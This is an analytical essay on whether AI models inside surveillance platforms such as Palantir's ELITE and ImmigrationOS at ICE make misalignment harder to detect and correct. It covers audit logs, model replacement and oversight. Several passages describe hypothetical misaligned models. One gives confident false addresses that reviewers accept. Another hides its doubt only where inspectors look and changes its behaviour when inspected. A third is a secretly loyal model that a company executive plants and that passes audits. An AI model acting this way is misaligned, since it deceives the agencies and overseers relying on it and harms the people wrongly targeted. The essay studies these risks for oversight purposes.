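# Whether AI in domestic surveillance platforms makes later misalignment harder to detect or correct

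## What a surveillance platform does and what misalignment means

An analytics platform is software that joins records from many sources and lets officials search, score and act on them. Governments use such platforms domestically for policing, immigration enforcement and similar work. In the United States, one large supplier is Palantir, whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that detains and deports people. By mid-2025, ICE was running large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, inside Palantir's software. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that Palantir had appeared for the first time in DHS's published inventory of AI uses.

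An official who opens such a platform depends on three organisations: the operating agency that uses it, the platform vendor that supplies it, and the model developer that trained the AI model inside it. At ICE, the vendor is Palantir, and the developer might be a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

AI safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which a model systematically pursues or favours something its developer and operator did not intend. Whoever deploys a misaligned model has to notice the problem and then fix it. A surveillance platform could plausibly make both jobs harder, because much of its work happens out of public view and many decisions come to depend on one system. It could also make them easier, because software can record each step in a way that human analysts cannot. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing roughly how the software works.

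### From records to a task

Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes the fixed sequence through which Foundry, the company's general data product, moves information. The summary covers the commercial product, and a police or immigration installation may differ in detail.

The sequence starts with data feeds, in which software connectors copy records from outside systems into the platform, on a schedule or as the records change. Some feeds come from other parts of government and some from companies. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes ICE's plan to buy a commercial feed.

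Next, the platform matches records that appear to belong to the same person. Code cleans the feeds, turns rows into "objects" (a person, a vehicle, a case) and links the objects to one another. TechSpot describes ImmigrationOS, a newer Palantir system for ICE, as reconciling identities across incomplete or noisy data. Matching errors can put one person's address or conviction in another person's record, or leave someone's new address in a file that isn't linked to them.

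Once the records are linked, officials can search them and the software can attach scores. ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people to arrest, gives each person's current address a confidence score, according to internal ICE material discussed in *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026). The official then sees a list or map showing only the results that passed the filters.

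In the last layer, the task, an officer assigns a lead, opens a case or sends a team, and the platform can write the result back to an outside system. This lets output become input, so if an officer accepts a wrong address, it may later reappear as one that an officer confirmed.

### Where a language model can sit

A language model can do several jobs in this sequence, and its mistakes become harder to see as the job grows. The smallest job is extraction. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the inventory entry for ELITE, commercial language models extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the leads. An officer who doubts an address can check it against the warrant.

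Summaries are harder to check. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a model used on ICE's tip line since May 2025. The model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever the tip's language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. To find out what a summary left out, an analyst has to read the whole tip, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

DHS also expects the categories to help staff reach urgent tips sooner, so the recommendation works as a crude ranking. Because staff look at the top of a ranking first, a tip that the model wrongly places at the bottom may wait a long time before anyone has a reason to question its placement.

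A model can also act as an agent, choosing its own steps and carrying them out. Palantir's *Tools* describes how customers can let a chatbot query records, call other functions, trigger operations in other Palantir applications and edit records. The customer decides whether an edit needs a user's confirmation or runs automatically. Penlink (2026), a vendor to law enforcement, has launched a product that gives investigative questions to several cooperating agents, and it says the product preserves human oversight. As DHS describes them, neither of the ICE uses above gives the model that much freedom.

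### One wrong address, four causes

In a hypothetical case, an enforcement list gives 14 Alder Street as the home of a man whom ICE wants to arrest, but he does not live there. A team arrives at dawn and wakes a family that has never heard of him.

Perhaps the model misread a smudged "41" on a scanned warrant. This is random error, and if the agency ran the same scan again the model would probably get it right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this intuition into a measurement. They asked models the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts:

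error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter among answers. The share of error that comes from variance ranges from 0 (every mistake repeats) to 1 (every mistake is inconsistent). Across the tasks Hägele and colleagues tried, that share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

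That is mildly reassuring, though the models tested (among them Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini) are well behind those of late 2026. On a long list, a small consistent bias can also do more damage than larger random errors, because it keeps affecting the same kind of person. The method has an important limit for surveillance as well, because computing bias requires knowing the right answer. The agency would need to know where the man really lives.

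In a second version of the story, the model copied the address correctly from a broker's record that was two years out of date. The fault is bias in the data. If the broker updates renters' files more slowly than homeowners' files, the wrong addresses will be concentrated among renters. Replacing the model would not fix this, because even a careful clerk working from the same file would produce the same list.

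Or a supervisor wanted to frighten a tenant organiser at 14 Alder Street and told the system to attach that address to an open case. This is misuse, in which a person uses the system for an improper purpose and the system does what that person asks. Good alignment doesn't protect against this and may make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper is concerned with much more capable future systems, but an obedient model is already useful to a bad supervisor.

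In the misaligned version, the file holds two addresses, and few documents support the newer one. During training, the developer rewarded answers that human graders accepted, and the model learned to prefer giving an address that officers will accept over honestly answering "unclear". So it reports Alder Street with a confident note, and it gives similarly confident answers wherever the evidence is weak. Neither the developer nor ICE wanted this. A more capable model might also learn which entries reviewers tend to open and express doubt only in those.

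*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar case as its example of misalignment, in which a model gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are false. The paper's definition requires the model to cause harm "knowingly", but it extends the word to cover a learned, "instinctive" bias, and it warns that its categories overlap. The definition used here requires only a systematic preference that nobody intended. A model that learned in training to treat certain surnames as suspicious is therefore misaligned, while a neutral model that reads a skewed feed is not.

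### A later model with the same permissions

Misalignment could matter even if ICE's models only copy addresses out of warrants, because agencies do not keep the same model for long. Palantir's *Model Catalog* tracks each language model from "experimental" to "deprecated", and according to Palantir's *Model deprecation*, any workflow that still calls a retired model fails until someone moves it to another one. Replacements arrive steadily. In July 2026 Palantir (2026) announced a new Google model and a way to upgrade many automations at once. The same month a customer, PellaML, asked about newer models on Palantir's forum in *When will GPT-5.6 Sol/Terra/Luna, Grok 4.5, and Claude Fable 5 be available*, and a reply promised GPT-5.6 "very soon" to customers who had already enabled OpenAI's models.

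Permissions may not change when the model does. In Palantir's *Scoped permissions*, an agent's access depends on the scope its builder selects when publishing it. Because the scope belongs to the agent, it would presumably still apply after the agent switched to a new model. Office procedures would carry over too. A review rule that made sense for a model that copied addresses could still be in force when its successor can plan searches and weigh evidence. The worry about later misalignment is mostly that a new model will inherit permissions and procedures chosen for an older one.

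Palantir urges customers to run evaluation suites before choosing a replacement model, but does not require them to. The federal government also checks changes through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies the security of cloud services. Under the older procedure in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, an agency official had to approve the addition of a model beforehand, and could afterwards make the provider fix problems or return to the previous version. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) removed the approval requirement for providers that adopt a new notification process.

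FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires a provider that adds a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to new services, to notify its customers within 10 business days after finishing. A provider must still give 30 business days' notice before adding an AI capability that handles federal data differently. FedRAMP opened the process to cloud providers generally in February 2026. Providers could adopt the current version of the rules from July 2026, and it becomes mandatory for certified services during 2027. After such a change, providers should verify that existing functions still work, which would catch a broken model more readily than a misaligned one that works well.

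### What detection and correction need

Detection means that someone who can act on the problem learns that the model is behaving wrongly and has evidence of it. The officer's screen shows 14 Alder Street identically in all four stories, so a reviewer needs information beyond what the screen shows to tell them apart.

One is a complete audit log, a record of who or what queried the system, when, and what came back. A good log should show the supervisor's instruction but may not show a model's own reasoning. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains why for intercepted communications. Older rules were written for analysts who type in a name or an email address, which leaves a trace. A language model searches by meaning and can surface a person whose name nobody entered, or write and refine its own search terms. A log that records only the analyst's question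 would miss most of what happened.

The reviewer also needs an independent record, which is evidence that did not pass through the system under review. For an address, this could be a lease or a neighbour's word. A second search in the same platform would not be independent, since it may repeat the first mistake. For some outputs, no such record can exist. As Just Security points out, if a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or something else prevented the attack.

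The last two requirements are access and skill. Someone has to be able to run the model repeatedly on old cases, and ideally to inspect its training data and internal weights, which vendors usually treat as proprietary. That person also has to be able to recognize a consistent bias across a thousand entries that each look plausible. Even a careful officer who checks one lead at a time is badly placed to notice it.

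Correction means changing, replacing or switching off the model, and repairing the records and decisions it affected. It starts with someone who has the authority to order it, who may not be the person who has the evidence of misalignment. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) links who holds power through an automated system to who has effective control of it. An agency that can legally order a change but cannot make one has little effective control.

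Palantir's instructions for retiring a model give a fair picture of what replacing one involves, although they cover routine replacement, not misbehaviour. Staff need permission to view and edit every affected workflow, and a substitute that does the job. They also need to find every place that calls the old model, and Palantir's automatic list omits workflows that nobody ran during the migration period. However, one action can replace the model across many functions at once, which is much faster than retraining a department's staff.

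Replacing the model doesn't remove the old addresses from the records or undo what officers did about them. Palantir keeps a retired model's historical data and logs, so a determined agency could trace at least some of the model's outputs, but it would still have to reopen the cases to repair past decisions.

### The comparison with separate databases

Whether a platform makes any of this harder should be judged against the same work done with separate databases and human analysts, which is how ICE did much of it a decade ago. *DHS Tracking of Visa Overstays is Hindered by Insufficient Technology* (2017), an audit by the DHS inspector general, describes headquarters analysts who sometimes checked up to 17 systems for a single lead. Staff kept between 10 and 40 passwords. Agents complained that paper files could take weeks to reach them, so they might be investigating someone who had already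 obtained a change of status.

This arrangement was not a good one, but it did lead to some cross-checking. Some ICE users distrusted a consolidated search tool and looked up the same data again in the older systems behind it. This could have caught errors in how the tool joined records, which a language model may now do, but not errors in the source records themselves. Analysts also have different prejudices and blind spots, while every copy of a model has the same ones. A shared fault spreads further, but it is also more regular, so an auditor with good logs might find it sooner than the differing faults of fifty people.

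The older arrangement also combined software and people. In fiscal year 2015, automated vetting closed or rerouted all but 145,001 of 971,305 possible overstay leads before the specialist unit processed them. The newer one differs in having more joined data and a model that can interpret text.

DHS's inventory entries, the reporting on ELITE and Palantir's documentation contain no case of a misaligned model in a surveillance platform. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because so little about these systems is public. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that the public still lacks information about ELITE's accuracy, its precise data sources and its safeguards for human review. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE.

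The evidence on misalignment in these systems is therefore indirect and comes from ordinary errors and misuse. Reviewers who miss plain mistakes, such as a misread house number, would probably also miss a model that goes wrong in a consistent and plausible way. Even reviewers who catch such mistakes might miss a capable misaligned model, because it could change its behavior in response to inspection.

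## The argument that concentrated data and authority weaken correction

When ICE's analysts worked across separate databases, a wrong record had to get past several people, and some of them distrusted the software enough to look things up twice. The main argument for expecting surveillance platforms to weaken correction is that they leave fewer such people and give the rest the same source to check against. It has four premises:

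1. One platform becomes the main source of facts about the people an agency deals with.
2. The officials who act on those facts, and the overseers who check the officials, both rely on the platform.
3. Fewer people can refuse to act on its output, or contradict it.
4. A fault in the model therefore meets less resistance, and removing it costs more.

The first three are empirical. Someone with enough access could check them at each agency, and they may hold at some agencies but not others. The fourth is partly an inference from the others, and it holds only if refusal and contradiction were catching faults before. Its claim about the difficulty of correction needs separate evidence, since an agency could rely on a platform completely and still be able to replace its model in an afternoon.

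The argument predates the current software. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) described existing AI as a possible "risk factor", meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. It included AI surveillance as an example because it gives states more knowledge of individuals and more power over them. The four premises concern the ability to respond, so they would matter even if platforms had no effect on how often models go wrong.

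### Control over what officials see

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". But a company's ambition is weak evidence of how far any agency depends on Palantir, and an agency can buy a central platform that its officers seldom use.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses the history of imperial China to explain why such a position brings power. An emperor had the final say but could not read every report from the provinces. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they gave the job to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, so they could choose which problems an emperor would treat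 as urgent without always needing to falsify anything.

According to Niu, software that retrieves, ranks and drafts material for officials occupies the same position. The official still signs, but approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. The comparison is imperfect, because the eunuchs wanted power and a ranking model may have no goals. This makes little difference to the official, since a tip ranked too low may go unread whatever the reason for its ranking.

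The problem gets worse when overseers use the same platform as the people they oversee. Suppose an officer and an inspector each miss one wrong address in five. If they check different evidence and their misses are unrelated, a wrong address gets past both of them one time in 25. If the inspector relies on the same platform entry as the officer, the figure stays close to one in five.

Cases in which overseers knew nothing are easier to find. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, list two secret risk-scoring systems, the Dutch welfare-fraud model SyRI and the "Quiet Skies" scoring of American air travellers. Legislators learned of such systems only after leaks, and discriminatory features went unnoticed for years. Barez and colleagues add that trade-secret law hides the technical details of contracts such as Palantir's even from well-resourced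 oversight committees. But secrecy can also hide separate databases from overseers, so these cases support the argument about concentration less than they first seem to.

### What human staff contribute

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a position paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. States have always needed people to carry out their decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues treat that need as a safeguard. In their account of the security apparatus, it restrains a government in two ways. The government must keep enough personnel willing to serve, and those personnel can use their discretion, as when an officer lets a minor offence go or finds reasons to put off an order. AI weakens the first restraint by doing the personnel's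 work, and the second because software can apply a rule every time.

The same people often restrain a government and correct a model, though these are different tasks. When an officer at 14 Alder Street listens to the neighbour and calls off the raid, the officer both restrains the state and exposes a bad record. If the agency takes away that officer's discretion, perhaps for a good reason such as consistency, it also loses a check on the model.

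Barez and colleagues connect gradual disempowerment to surveillance, warning that systems like the Integrated Joint Operations Platform could let a state disregard its citizens' interests. Chinese authorities use the platform in Xinjiang to combine camera, WiFi and checkpoint data and flag people as risky. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites reporting that simple rules determine whom the authorities detain, without any machine-learning prediction. Concentrated data and authority can evidently do immense harm without a misaligned model.

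Officials sometimes use their discretion to refuse an order outright. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals made the order public and damaging, which may be as much as refusal usually achieves.

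*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal orders, whereas an AI can finish some tasks quickly and without complaint while appearing to defer. A developer can train a model to refuse such orders too, and Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make government AI follow the law. But all copies of a model will tend to refuse the same things, so if the training missed a case, no individual copy is likely to refuse.

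*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, disputes how far this reasoning goes. It argues that if AI is aligned, power will probably be concentrated among a few people, but they would have truthful AI to warn them before they lost control themselves. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, though it also grants that competition could make misalignment much harder to handle. Both replies assume things that are in doubt here, since a misaligned model might give no truthful warning, and people can respond to a problem only if they notice it.

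### Models secretly loyal to one person

Davidson and colleagues also worry about models that someone has deliberately corrupted. A secretly loyal model would appear to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. They think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. In their scenario, AI systems have replaced the company's researchers, so no human colleague is there to object when the chief executive tells the systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, which governments and armies eventually deploy.

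In a surveillance platform, such a model might move the executive's critics up a list of leads or quietly drop the executive's friends from it. From the agency's side this is misalignment, because the agency did not intend it, although one person at the developer did. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a planted loyalty from scheming, in which a model learns strategic deception that nobody intended. An agency would have much the same task detecting either one, but a planted loyalty would be harder to correct, because agencies depend on the developer to repair a faulty model and the developer's own chief might have planted the fault.

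Auditors might miss a secret loyalty because the company has better AI than they do, or because it withholds the model's internals and training data on grounds of security or intellectual property. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testing mostly failed to reveal narrow hidden loyalties in test models, while inspecting the training data exposed them. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical work. They expected this to become easier as AI took over that work, but acknowledged that detection would improve as well.

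One recommendation is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In a surveillance platform, one developer's model could extract addresses and another's could check them. Using several suppliers would not be enough by itself, because their systems can be different adaptations of the same underlying model and carry the same loyalty.

### Why correction would have to fail

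None of this shows that correction fails. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that surveillance and automated decision support may expand the influence of whoever controls them, but they argue that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that it leads to either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Similarly, they argue that people who delegate work to AI may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their paper is about the fate of civilisation, but claims about something as small as a list of addresses need the same explanation.

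This objection is serious because an agency might take all its facts from one platform and still correct it promptly. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, human review is largely a formality unless reviewers have good evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to change the outcome. The officer at Alder Street might have the authority to call off the raid and ten minutes to decide, but nothing to check the address against. Access to a recent lease would solve that problem without any change to the platform.

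A defender of the argument can answer that the means of correction fail together because they rely on the same source. Sienicki and Sienicki describe common-mode failure, in which one weakness makes several services fail under similar conditions. An officer, an inspector and a judge who all read the platform's version of a case could all be wrong for the same reason. This would explain why correction fails, but it remains a hypothesis until someone shows, for a particular agency, that all three read the same version.

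Correction might also fail because it is too slow. Sienicki and Sienicki write this condition as

τ(capability) < τ(response)

where the left side is the typical interval between important changes to a system, and the right side is the time needed to assess a change and respond adequately. An agency that receives a new model every four months and takes nine months to review one will finish each review after the model has gone. The inequality doesn't prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may cover the new model and the agency can postpone using it.

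### The case for a single platform

Scattered systems can also be hard to correct. An auditor checking forty databases needs access to each one and has to reconcile forty kinds of record. A repair has to be made in all forty, and someone may well miss one. On a single platform, the logs can share one format, though agencies may not keep or read them. The vendor can patch the software once for everybody, and one switch can stop the model everywhere.

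Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, which operate in more than 6,000 American cities, show the problems with fragmentation. Sania and colleagues rate this network the most fragmented of the six systems they compared. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect, police forces search it, and nobody is clearly responsible for the whole network. The company cannot detect abuse by users. Because the network has no central decision-maker, it has been difficult to regulate and would be hard to dismantle.

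The same comparison also provides evidence against centralisation, because fewer institutions can veto or constrain a centralised system. For example, Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition payment system, is exempt from legal oversight of biometric systems. A single switch helps only if whoever controls it wants to use it. A central update can also install a new fault everywhere at once.

City officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam's government built and owned. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship, and the city ended the project after a series of bias audits. Amsterdam had piloted the model before any full launch and worked with outside evaluators. Six systems, chosen partly because enough public information existed about them, cannot establish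 a pattern. The fault was also an ordinary statistical bias, which is easier to find than misalignment in a model that behaves well when tested. Still, access to the model and an owner willing to act seem to explain why SlimmeCheck was dismantled, and a single platform could have both.

Sania and colleagues define centralisation by how much executive authorities control a system and how many data sources feed it. The practical advantages of a single platform come from joining the data and the software, and don't require one official to control everything. A government could run one platform, let an outside inspector suspend any model in it, and keep the source records open to the officers who act on them. People could then still refuse or contradict the output, even if the platform became the main source of facts.

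### A model that only copies text

A model that copies addresses out of warrants can pursue very little, because it has no tools and doesn't choose its next task. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same model can have different implications in different deployments, because restricted permissions limit its influence. A more capable model doesn't automatically gain broader permissions.

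For the extraction that DHS describes at ICE, this objection largely succeeds. A misaligned extractor could pick the older of two addresses, leave out an alias, or report a smudged number as certain. It could also treat some names differently, since the names are on the page. But it could not plan around an inspection over several weeks or alter the logs afterwards. The harm would come from many small choices in the same direction, and an auditor could find them by comparing a sample with the original documents.

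The objection holds only while the restrictions remain in place, and it is weaker for a model that summarises or ranks, because mistakes in summaries and rankings are harder to check.

### Misuse by officials

Officials who abuse a platform may be a greater danger than misaligned models. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI-enabled enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the agents. Moscow introduced Sfera to speed up fare payment, but Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after the system identified them. These detentions did not require a misaligned model. Misuse of surveillance systems is well documented and misalignment in them is not, so on present evidence misuse deserves more attention.

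Misalignment also needs different remedies from misuse. A legislature can address misuse by limiting the purposes for which officials may search, punishing improper searches and protecting staff who refuse orders. Addressing misalignment requires repeated tests of the model, evidence from outside the platform and the practical ability to replace what fails. Some measures that help with one problem can worsen the other. Giving a model latitude to refuse officials would frustrate a vindictive supervisor, but a misaligned model could use the same latitude to resist correction.

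*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI changes the nature of the state whoever runs it, so the danger is not limited to AI reaching the wrong hands. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter linked misuse to misalignment more concretely, arguing that people who seize power through AI have to trust it and cannot easily use humans to control it. On a smaller scale, a supervisor who hides improper searches from colleagues also hides the model's answers from people who might have noticed something odd about them.

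### What would count for and against each premise

Counts of publicly known failures can't settle whether concentrated data and authority weaken correction. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024, in what Niu calls a "plausibility probe", and found that higher state capacity and digitalisation were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after controlling for the growth of each country's AI sector. Niu suspects that governments handled failures out of public view, but the more capable governments may have had fewer failures.

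More useful evidence would come from inside agencies. Niu suggests looking for evidence chains that have become harder to audit, narrower choices at the moment of decision, and weaker routes for contesting a result. For the four premises, the telling observations would be roughly these:

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One platform becomes the main source of facts | Officers stop opening the source systems, or lose access to them | Officers regularly consult source records and act on them when they differ |
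| Officials and overseers both rely on it | Inspectors choose their samples from the platform and check them there | Inspectors use leases, court files or interviews, and find faults that way |
| Fewer people can refuse or contradict it | Staff who question a lead face penalties, or have no way to change the record | Staff reject bad leads at a steady rate, and their objections lead to corrections |
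| Faults meet less resistance and cost more to remove | Similar faults last longer than they did in separate systems, or an agency keeps a model it knows to be faulty because work would stop without it | Staff find faults sooner, one repair removes them everywhere, and the agency reopens affected cases |

A fall in the number of rejected leads could mean better leads or less scrutiny. An agency could tell the two apart by including addresses it knows are wrong in a training exercise and counting how many its officers catch, first with the platform alone and then with the source records as well. This would measure how well officers catch ordinary errors, but it would give only an upper bound on how well they would catch errors introduced by a misaligned model that had learned which entries they tend to check.

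## How records become enforcement leads at ICE

Leaks, court testimony and government notices now show most of the path a record takes from an agency's files to an officer's list of people to arrest. At ICE, the record passes through Palantir's case management system, an addition to it called ImmigrationOS, and ELITE, the app officers use to choose whom to look for.

### The case system and ImmigrationOS

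Investigative Case Management (ICM) is the oldest part. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), a critical survey for the American Civil Liberties Union, traces Palantir's role in it back to 2014. Agents use ICM to manage a case through to prosecution or deportation. From the same screen, they can search connected systems at other agencies, including the FBI and the database that monitors foreign students. A search can return someone's relatives, employer, phone records, and home and work addresses. Agents also add data, and internal training documents showed them how to upload files from seized phones. ICM holds records on US citizens too, because ICE also investigates crimes that citizens commit.

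Palantir's work for ICE used to centre on those criminal investigations, which belong to the agency's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) branch. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 article that draws on internal ICE material, reports that the company began building for the deportation branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, in 2025. After a three-week coding sprint, ICE amended an existing Palantir contract. The aim was to locate people the government had marked for deportation.

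ICE gave its own account of the purchase in a notice of April 17, 2025. In ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the agency named the addition the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, and listed three functions:

- "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization" would streamline how ICE selects and apprehends people, especially affiliates of transnational criminal organisations, violent criminals and visa overstays.
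- "Self-Deportation Tracking" would show in near real time who was leaving the country on their own, and pass this to the systems that set enforcement priorities.
- "Immigration Lifecycle Process" would manage the whole path from identification to removal, including the logistics of deportation.

The targeting function produces the leads, but the notice doesn't specify how the software should recognise a violent criminal or a gang affiliate. Someone has to turn those phrases into rules about specific database fields. The American Immigration Council writes in *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* that designing such a system means deciding which data to include, what prompts an alert and what gets overlooked. Those choices can produce a skewed list even if every record is accurate and no language model is involved.

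Departure tracking also affects the list. A person should come off it when their departure is recorded, so a missed departure could leave officers looking for someone who left the country months ago.

Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* reported that ICE paid about $30 million for ImmigrationOS and awarded the work without competition, saying only Palantir could deliver in time. According to a copy of the notice on HigherGov, a commercial tracker, titled *Investigative Case Management*, work would run from April 14 to September 25, 2025, with a prototype due by the end of that period, under a task order that can extend to September 2027.

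Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes ImmigrationOS as a layer on top of ICM, and ELITE as the interface that makes the underlying records usable by officers in the field. According to the article, ELITE also appears to draw on the Data Analysis System, an older ICE database for locating people subject to removal. This account is a trade publication's reconstruction, based partly on procurement records, and may be wrong about how the systems connect.

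### Where ELITE's addresses come from

ELITE's user guide, which 404 Media obtained, names three sources of addresses: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and "CLEAR". The last is probably the commercial product of that name from Thomson Reuters, a frequent ICE contractor, but the company did not respond when 404 Media asked. HHS stands out because, as the digital rights group EFF points out, it includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients who give a clinic their address may not expect it to appear on an enforcement map.

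The guide also describes ELITE as "integrating new data sources", and later reporting supports this. Besides the LexisNexis feed that it planned to buy for a Palantir platform, ICE planned to add voter data to ELITE. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, reported on an internal HSI document from July 2026 that described records on voters in six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". HSI's Innovation Lab had already "enriched" the records, which usually means merging them with other data, but the document did not specify what the lab had added.

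A voter's address could be wrong because the state's roll was out of date, because the lab attached it to the wrong person, or because something went wrong when the data entered ELITE. A label such as "state voter file" would identify only the original source, which isn't enough to trace the mistake to one of these steps.

It is also unclear whom an auditor should ask. After court filings alleged that ICE was storing dossiers on people who observe its operations, Palantir said that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson reads the July document as evidence against this account, since HSI was waiting for Palantir to enter the records. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir's engineers load data on ICE's instructions. An auditor would still need records from both Palantir and ICE to find out who changed what.

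### From a map to an approved list

Officers usually see this data as points on a map. In ELITE's "Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab", they can filter people by biographical details, location, operation and criminality, then select them one at a time or draw a shape around an area to see everyone inside it. They can also look up up to 50 people at once by name, date of birth or Alien Number, the government's identifier for each immigrant.

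Selecting a person opens a dossier with their name, photograph, Alien Number, date of birth and full address. The address's source and a confidence score out of 100 appear beside it; the guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. Officers build a list from these selections, supervisors approve it, and a team goes out to make arrests.

404 Media later published a retyped version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. A summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in US immigration policy, mentions a heat map, exportable target lists, and links to other platforms that hold data on encounters, cases and detention. Exporting lists could make correction harder, because a wrong address that ICE fixes in ELITE might remain in a list that an officer saved earlier.

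Leadership can also define groups of people for "special operations", which officers then use to filter the map. According to the Project's summary, officers may need to turn off some of ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations, but the summary doesn't specify which ones. If they include the filters that hide weak or outdated leads, the same database would produce a worse list on the days when ICE sends out the most people.

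The guide includes a reminder that officers should do their "due diligence on each target to confirm removability prior to action", meaning they should confirm that the law allows the government to deport the person. An officer could do this correctly and still go to the wrong house, because a person's immigration status doesn't show whether their address is current.

Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports that a senior official, speaking at a trade show in May 2026, described the result as a list of some 20 million people within easy reach. Cox reports that ICE arrested more than 51,000 people that July. Even if all those arrests had come from the list, ICE would have reached only about one in 390 of the people on it. With so many names and so few arrests,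 whoever or whatever narrows the list has a large influence on who gets arrested, and much of the narrowing happens through the filters, the score and the map.

### What the confidence score measures

According to the user guide, the score depends on where an address came from and how recent it is. The guide, as 404 Media describes it, gives no formula. Nobody outside ICE and Palantir knows how many points a warrant adds compared with a Medicaid record, or how quickly an address loses points as it ages.

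Officers seem to read the score as a probability. A deportation officer identified in court records as JB, testifying about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, said ELITE "gives you a probability" and added that nothing is ever 100 percent. If a score of 77.25 is a probability, about 77 of every 100 people with that score should live at the listed address. Until someone checks a large number of addresses and compares the results with the scores, the scores can be treated only as a ranking.

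ICE may already have the information to check ELITE's address predictions. According to 404 Media, it pays private investigators, bounty hunters and skip tracers (people who specialise in finding those who have moved) to help verify addresses. Their visits produce independent records that could be used to test ELITE's confidence scores. ICE has not published any comparison between their findings and ELITE's predictions.

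If the score really depends only on a record's source and age, it would also not reflect errors a model makes in reading the document. Suppose a model reads a warrant from last month and copies "41" as "14". The false address would get the high score that the warrant deserves, because the source is good and the date is recent. ICE could measure separately how certain the extraction was, and may already do so, but neither the guide's description of the score nor DHS's inventory mentions such a measure.

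### What the language model does

According to DHS, ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. ELITE then adds those addresses to its leads. The models are commercially available, and their providers trained them without ICE data. In use, they process live ICE records, including some from the Enforcement Integrated Database, a central ICE data store. DHS's inventory lists June 7, 2025 as the date ELITE's AI became operational.

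The job includes "normalization", which means putting an address into a standard form. A computer can't place "Alder St, upstairs, ask for Ray" on a map until something decides that this means Alder Street, and in which town. A person who types up the warrant may leave out the town because local readers know it. Normalization therefore involves small guesses, and a consistent bias is more likely to arise in those guesses than in copying a clearly printed line.

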